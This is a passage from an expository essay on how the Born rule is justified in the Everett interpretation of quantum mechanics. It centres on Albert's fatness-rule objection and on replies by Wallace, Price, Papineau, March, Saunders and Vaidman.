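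Mallah's other objection is stronger. He argues that diachronic consistency makes sense only if whatever plays the role of probability is conserved, so that later events on a branch cannot change how much the branch counts. The diet example supports this. The later selves are indifferent to their body mass, so the axiom requires that a change in body mass not alter each branch's share of concern. Unlike body mass, branch weight meets the conservation condition, because quantum evolution preserves a branch's total weight however the branch divides. Mandolesi points out that Everett had already shown that if a measure on branches depends only on their amplitudes and is preserved by further branching, it must equal branch weight. Mallah concludes that Wallace has assumed what he set out to prove.

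That goes too far, because Wallace argues for the axiom from the nature of agency and does not simply assert that concern is conserved. But it does show that the argument must rule out every case in which an agent's later conduct affects how much a branch matters to him, including cases in which he could manage his life perfectly well.

### Weighing the agent only once

Albert's agent might try to avoid the conflict by fixing each branch's share of his concern at the moment of splitting, using branch weight times his body mass at that time. In the diet example both selves weigh 75 kg when they separate, so each gets half of his concern, whatever they weigh later. Changing weight at a cost of 0.05 would then reduce the value of the bet from 0.50 to 0.45, and he would agree with his later selves that it was a bad idea.

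If the repaired rule uses the agent's body mass at the moment of splitting, it is just the Born rule. Decoherence separates the branches far faster than anybody can gain weight, so his mass at that moment is practically the same on all of them. The repaired rule can differ from the Born rule only if he weighs himself some time later. If he waits a month, his earlier self wants the winner to eat as much as possible during that month, and the conflict between his earlier and later selves returns.

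The agent also has to decide which splitting starts the month. Wallace stresses that branching is continuous and that physics does not divide it into separate events. Slightly vague timing would do no harm, since nobody's weight changes much in a second. But to apply a rule with a month's delay, the agent needs a list of the splittings that count, and he would have to draw it up himself.

Suppose he does. He counts only the electron measurement, and a machine then brings his weight to 90 kg on the up branch and 60 kg on the down branch while he is unconscious. He weighs himself when he wakes and never changes his shares of concern again. His later selves have no chance to object before the weighing and no reason to object afterwards. As before, act A is worth 0.6 and act B is worth 0.4.

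Now the later selves erase every record, including the record of the weighing, and everyone ends at 75 kg. The agent's shares of concern are already fixed, so A followed by erasure is still worth 0.6 and B followed by erasure 0.4. This keeps him diachronically consistent, so step 3 of the proof now works. But step 4 fails, because he violates state supervenience by giving different values to two acts that produce the same physical state.

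Whether that is irrational is also disputed. Wallace defends state supervenience mainly by arguing that there is no real branching structure beyond a certain level of detail, so an agent cannot base his preferences on the exact sequence of steps that produced a state. Mandolesi replies that bets take long enough for relevant things to happen along the way, and that one could describe the history at its important steps without describing every instant. The final state cannot be relied on to preserve whatever matters about the history, because the proof applies the axiom just after an erasure has destroyed the records. Jansson (2016), in *Against the Principle of "State Supervenience"*, argues that Everettians cannot defend the principle as a requirement of rationality unless they already rely on probabilistic notions. Even so, the repaired rule requires the agent to distinguish between two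 futures that no one living in them could ever tell apart.

He could avoid this by letting his concern depend on the history that his successors remember. Kent suggests a strategy of this kind for counting successors. If an experiment has three outcomes, and one leads to a further experiment with two outcomes, the two successors who remember both experiments get a weight of 1/6 each and the other two get 1/3 each. Albert's agent could similarly use the body masses written in a logbook at the weighing. The logbook is part of the final state, so he would respect state supervenience again. But before the bet he would want the winner to change the entry to 100 kg and the loser to change it to 50 kg. These changes would raise the value of act A from 0.60 to 0.67, but neither successor would have any reason to make them.

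## What may an agent care about across branches?

Body mass is only one example of Albert's wider claim, which is that the derivation tries to fix an agent's preferences among branching futures from his preferences among non-branching ones. He compares this to deriving a taste in films from a taste in ice cream. If someone ranked a life in New York against a life in Boston, and every other reward against every other, you would know what he wants when only one of them will happen, but not what he wants when several will happen on different branches. He might want his successors to lead varied lives, or want exactly one of them to live in New York.

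These wishes depart further from the Born rule than the fatness rule does. Albert's fat agent still values an act by a weighted average of its rewards, which can't be higher than the best of those rewards. Someone who wants one successor in New York and the rest in Boston prefers that mixture to having all of them in the same city, so no caring measure over the two cities can produce that preference.

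Wallace reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin has gone further in seminars. Maudlin argues that because Everettian quantum theory is deterministic, an agent chooses between known futures, and the only rule for such choices is that preferences be transitive. Any transitive ranking should therefore be acceptable. Wallace answers that even in a deterministic world an agent has to keep his preferences consistent over time and value the same state of affairs equally however it is described.

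### Variety among successors

The philosopher Adam Elga suggested a rule of this kind in a seminar in 2004. Suppose a student prefers physics to history but likes both, and would most like to study physics on one branch and history on another. Physics is worth 1 to her and history 0.8. If the branches have equal weight, the mixture is worth 0.9 under the Born rule, less than physics alone, but she values it at 1.1.

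Wallace asks what stops the successor who got history from switching to physics, since switching wouldn't harm her counterpart. If she would switch, the student's original preference violates diachronic consistency. If she wouldn't, then studying history because a quantum device chose it must be a different and better reward than studying history in the ordinary way. If that reward has a utility of 1.2, the mixture is worth 1.1 under the Born rule, so there is no counterexample. Wallace compares her to a student in a single world who prefers physics but would rather let a coin decide, perhaps because she finds it comforting not to have to choose.

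The comparison works if the student values something that a successor can find in her own branch, such as the memory of having left the choice to the device. But suppose the student still wants one of each even though both successors will forget the device. Their branches then contain only ordinary physics and ordinary history, so neither has a special reward that could be assigned a higher utility. Wallace would have to rely instead on diachronic consistency, as he does against the fatness rule.

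That answer applies to Albert's lover of variety, but it is weakest when the person likes physics and history equally. Neither successor then minds which subject she gets, so the axiom requires the person to be indifferent now between having one successor in each subject and having both in physics. The person prefers one in each, but neither successor will resist that plan unless someone pays one of them to switch. It is hard to see how such a mild conflict could make agency impossible.

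The wish for exactly one successor in New York has a different problem, because the agent has no definite number of successors. The one who moves there will have branched many times by the time he arrives. Wallace's objection to counting branches therefore applies before his answer to Elga does. Albert's agent could instead wish to live in New York only on the branches where a ten-outcome measurement gives a seven. This wish makes sense, but it is a taste for variety, so it falls under Elga's case. Either the successor in New York would rather leave, or part of his reward is being the one the measurement sent there, or the agent cares about a pattern across branches that none of his successors cares about.

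### Fairness among successors

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), the philosopher Huw Price gives a general reason to expect such preferences. Decision theory lets people care about anything real, and if Everett is right, the whole branching state is real. Price writes, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". Maximising utility weighted by branch weight is itself a way of ranking whole branching states, so someone who already ranks them differently would be irrational to do it. Price thinks the derivation excludes such people only by assuming from the start that utilities are assigned to what happens within branches.

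Price also argues that some of these people would be reasonable. In his example, a shark bites off a swimmer's right leg, and a clinic offers to grow a replacement by copying the left one. The operation has a small risk of leaving the swimmer with no legs, and he accepts. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with none. Price finds this much worse than the original risk, and no better if the copy is on another branch with very low weight. He suggests that an Everettian might treat her successors as a just person treats a group, and refuse to let any of them fall below some baseline to give the others a modest benefit.

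Wallace replies that the utility function can capture much of this. Suppose that an operation gives a benefit of 5 on 99 per cent of the branch weight and leaves a legless successor on the rest. If being legless has a utility of −10, the operation is worth 4.85 and the agent accepts it. If she lowers that utility to −1,000 out of concern for the successor, the operation is worth −5.05 and she refuses it, but she follows the Born rule in both cases.

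A baseline that no successor may fall below, however low the weight of his branch, violates Wallace's continuity axiom, which says that a sufficiently small change in an act cannot reverse a strict preference. An agent might prefer $100 to $90, yet prefer $90 to an act that pays $100 except on branches where someone suffers terribly, no matter how small the total weight of those branches. Wallace thinks that no physical agent could draw such infinitely fine distinctions. He adds that the proof needs continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that the Born rule could be extended to allow them. This extension would suit Price's agent better than a flat prohibition on disaster, which would forbid practically every act, since practically every act leads to some disaster on a branch of minute weight. An agent with an infinite aversion to disaster could still choose the act that gives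 disaster the least total weight.

Neither reply covers another of Price's examples. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal division, although the unequal one leaves no child worse off. An agent might likewise prefer equality among successors on seven branches of equal weight. No utility function on which more money is better can favour equality here, however steeply it penalises poverty, and the example involves no infinite harm. Six successors would prefer the unequal division and the seventh gets the same either way, so the agent again violates diachronic consistency.

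In a panel discussion, Greaves replied to Price that fair division concerns different people, while an Everettian's successors are all herself. Price thinks this makes no difference, because decision theory is concerned with what the person choosing cares about now and has never required a gambler to be the person who collects the winnings. A parent can bet on behalf of a child, and someone on their deathbed can bet on a future they won't see.

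### Wanting or expecting?

So far, the only way to criticise an agent's concern for his successors has been to show that it is inconsistent. Papineau's distinction between wanting and expecting suggests another. The two differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. If it rains, you were wrong to expect sunshine, but there was nothing wrong with wanting it. So if a caring measure is a kind of expectation, Albert's agent could be consistent and still mistaken, like someone who gives heads a probability of 99/100 on a fair coin.

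*Transcript discussion Albert* replies that "expectation" is the wrong word, since nobody can expect one result more than another when all of them are certain. Price reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that in a single world we may discount unlikely victims because we are confident they will never exist. A swimmer who accepts a small risk of losing both legs can ignore the legless man he might become, because there will probably be no such man. If the world branches, that man certainly exists on a low-weight branch, so a caring measure would need a different reason for discounting him.

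The caring measure therefore fits neither of Papineau's categories well. Albert's two-button test shows that it isn't a desire to be fat, and it multiplies the agent's utilities as a probability would. But it can't be wrong in anything like the way an ordinary probability can, by being a bad guide to what happens. Body mass is also as real as branch weight, so Papineau would need a reason for saying that the measure ought to match branch weight rather than body mass.

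### If the Born rule is only permitted

Papineau answers that nobody has a deeper reason to bet by the probabilities in a single world either. Suppose that a roulette wheel has a two-thirds chance of red and someone offers you even money. You should bet on red, but a guarantee of winning can't be the reason, because you aren't sure to win on this spin or to come out ahead after ten. Papineau concludes that betting by the known probabilities is a basic principle with no deeper justification. An Everettian can adopt the same principle for branch weights and be no worse off than someone who believes in a single world.

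Papineau thinks the Everettian agent is better off than an ordinary gambler. The ordinary gambler wants to win money, so he can always ask why he should maximise expected utility, which is a different goal. Papineau contrasts him with a rich gambler who cares only about making good bets, and who has everything he wanted as soon as he places one. The Everettian is in a similar position, because once she has arranged to win on two-thirds of the branch weight, there is no further fact about whether the bet succeeded.

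Albert's agent is no counterexample to this view, because Papineau doesn't claim to derive the Born rule from anything. But if an agent adopts the fatness rule as his own basic principle, Papineau can only tell him that it is the wrong one. Wallace agrees that it would be unfair to demand more of an Everettian than of anyone else, though he believes he can supply more.

Price denies that the ordinary and Everettian cases are on a par. If a map marks drinking water in blue, nobody needs a further principle to explain why thirsty people should walk towards the blue, since it is there to show them where to find water. Probabilities are likewise for making decisions when you don't know what will happen, so the ordinary case needs no further principle. But the Everettian has no such uncertainty, so this explanation isn't available. Albert replied to Papineau that our ignorance about probability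 doesn't entitle us to call just anything by that name. One of the few things we thought we knew about probability is that it applies where a single outcome occurs.

Even a successful account of betting would leave Albert's other main objection, that the Everett interpretation can't explain the frequencies in our laboratory records. Someone in the Oxford audience suggested that we see Born-rule frequencies because the vast majority of branches have them, just as a shuffled pack of cards is disordered because the vast majority of arrangements are. Albert answered that the explanation for cards depends on our ignorance of how the pack started out. The Everettian picture has no such ignorance, and no chance event, such as the real observer landing on a branch at random, to take its place.

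Another suggestion was that you saw these frequencies because you are on this branch. Albert replied that anything could be explained this way: "everything happens with certainty. Let's go home." This objection would stand even if the fatness rule were irrational. A proof that rational people bet at two to one on up shows only how rational people bet. It doesn't explain the frequencies in the laboratory's records, which were there whether or not anyone was betting.

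### Does anyone need the theorem?

If the records are what matter, they may support the Born rule without decision theory, as Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued in 2014. The philosopher Eleanor March restates their argument as a dilemma in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*. For observers on branches whose records differ greatly from the Born rule, the theorem conflicts with ordinary induction, because induction supports betting according to those records while the theorem requires betting by branch weight. All other observers have records that match the Born rule, so induction alone justifies using it and they don't need the theorem.

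James Read answered the first half in 2018 by arguing that observers with deviant records will stop believing the Everett interpretation, so the theorem will no longer apply to them. He accepted most of the second half, and thought the theorem matters mainly to someone who believes the interpretation without statistical evidence for or against it. March objects that Read's answer doesn't fit the standard account of learning, on which a person who is certain of a theory can never lose that certainty by updating on evidence. She prefers to read the theorem as a statement about the credence you should give each result conditional on the Everett interpretation and a particular state, which is a credence equal to the result's branch weight. You can accept this without believing the interpretation, and deviant records will then count against the interpretation in the usual way.

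March replies to the charge of redundancy that the theorem connects the interpretation to the evidence. Greaves and Wayne Myrvold have shown that suitable agents who update on a long series of results will come to believe that "branch weights" are close to the frequencies they observe. But in their work, "branch weight" means whatever number should govern an agent's concern, and their result doesn't identify that number with the squared amplitude. Without that identification, the interpretation makes no statistical prediction, so a record of results can't confirm it. March grants that an Everettian could add the Born rule as a postulate and would then have no use for the theorem, but many Everettians don't want to add anything.

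Without this identification, Albert's agent can still agree with a follower of the Born rule about much of what the theory predicts. In 1,000 measurements with equal weights for up and down, the branches with fewer than 450 or more than 550 ups have a total weight of about 0.14 per cent. If the agent's body mass at the end is between 50 and 100 kg on every branch, the weighted fatness rule can at most double their share of his concern, to less than 0.3 per cent. He will therefore regard a record of about 500 ups as what the theory predicts.

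The record still doesn't refute his way of betting. Suppose that up and down have equal branch weight, and that each measurement briefly takes him to 90 kg on up or 60 kg on down. If he judges each bet by his body mass at that moment, he will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on up. If he pays that much every time, then after 1,000 bets he will be about $100 poorer on branches with nearly all the weight. In a single world, this would be strong evidence that 0.6 was too high. But he never estimated that up would occur 60 per cent of the time, so the losses don't show that he was wrong about anything. They do reveal a conflict between his earlier and later selves. If he will be back at 75 kg on every branch when the series ends, and at the outset he judges the whole series by his body mass at the end, he will reject it, yet he will still accept each bet when it comes.

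An agent who used a different rule would also read the record differently. If he multiplies branch weight by 1.5 for every up in his logbook, he will treat about 600 ups as normal and 500 as strong evidence against the theory. An Everettian needs either the theorem or a postulate to say that he has misread the evidence.

### Counting states and locating oneself

Saunders, long a leading defender of the interpretation, now offers a different basis for the Born rule. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, he uses the states that decoherence picks out to divide the quantum state into a finite number of parts of equal amplitude. An outcome's probability is the proportion of parts in which it occurs. If up has a weight of two-thirds and there are 300 parts, it occurs in 200 of them. The old rule of counting outcomes would instead assign up a probability of one half. Saunders models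 his method on how the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs counted imaginary gases, except that the parts Saunders counts all exist.

The fatness rule is no objection to Saunders's counting rule as an account of probability, because the proportion of parts in which an outcome occurs doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. It does raise a question about how to divide the state, since Albert's agent could use parts with equal values of branch weight times body mass. If he weighs 90 kg on up and 60 kg on down and the two have equal weights, up will occur in 60 parts out of 100, and finer divisions will give the same proportion. Saunders can reply that amplitude belongs to quantum mechanics itself and fits the practice of statistical physics. That is a good reason for a physicist to count Saunders's way, but the agent will still ask why his concern should follow the count.

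The physicist Lev Vaidman bases probability on an observer's ignorance of where he is. In *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation* (2025), he refers to an experiment in which the observer takes a sleeping pill and wakes in one of two places, depending on the result. Before opening his eyes, each successor can know the complete state of the universe and still wonder which successor he is. Vaidman measures the probability by what the successor would pay for a bet on the answer. He insists that the successors must already differ physically, for instance in location, since otherwise there is only one observer, who has nothing to be ignorant of.

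Vaidman treats bets that someone places before the split, because he cares more about some of his successors than others, as a separate matter. Albert's agent is therefore a problem for him only if the agent turns his rule into a belief and says on waking that he is probably the fatter one. The fatness rule then violates the assumption from which Vaidman derives the Born rule, that an operation in one place cannot affect anything somewhere remote. If the two successors weigh 90 kg and 60 kg, the heavier one gives himself a probability of 0.6 of being where he is. Feeding the other one, far away, until he also weighs 90 kg lowers that probability to 0.5.

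The assumption is less obvious for beliefs about one's own location than for physical events. Vaidman compares a waking observer to Dr Evil, who in a philosophical thought experiment has to consider whether he is the original on the Moon or a duplicate on Earth. Making the duplicate does seem to change what Dr Evil should believe about where he is, even if it happens far away. But making a duplicate adds someone he might be, unlike making an existing duplicate fatter.
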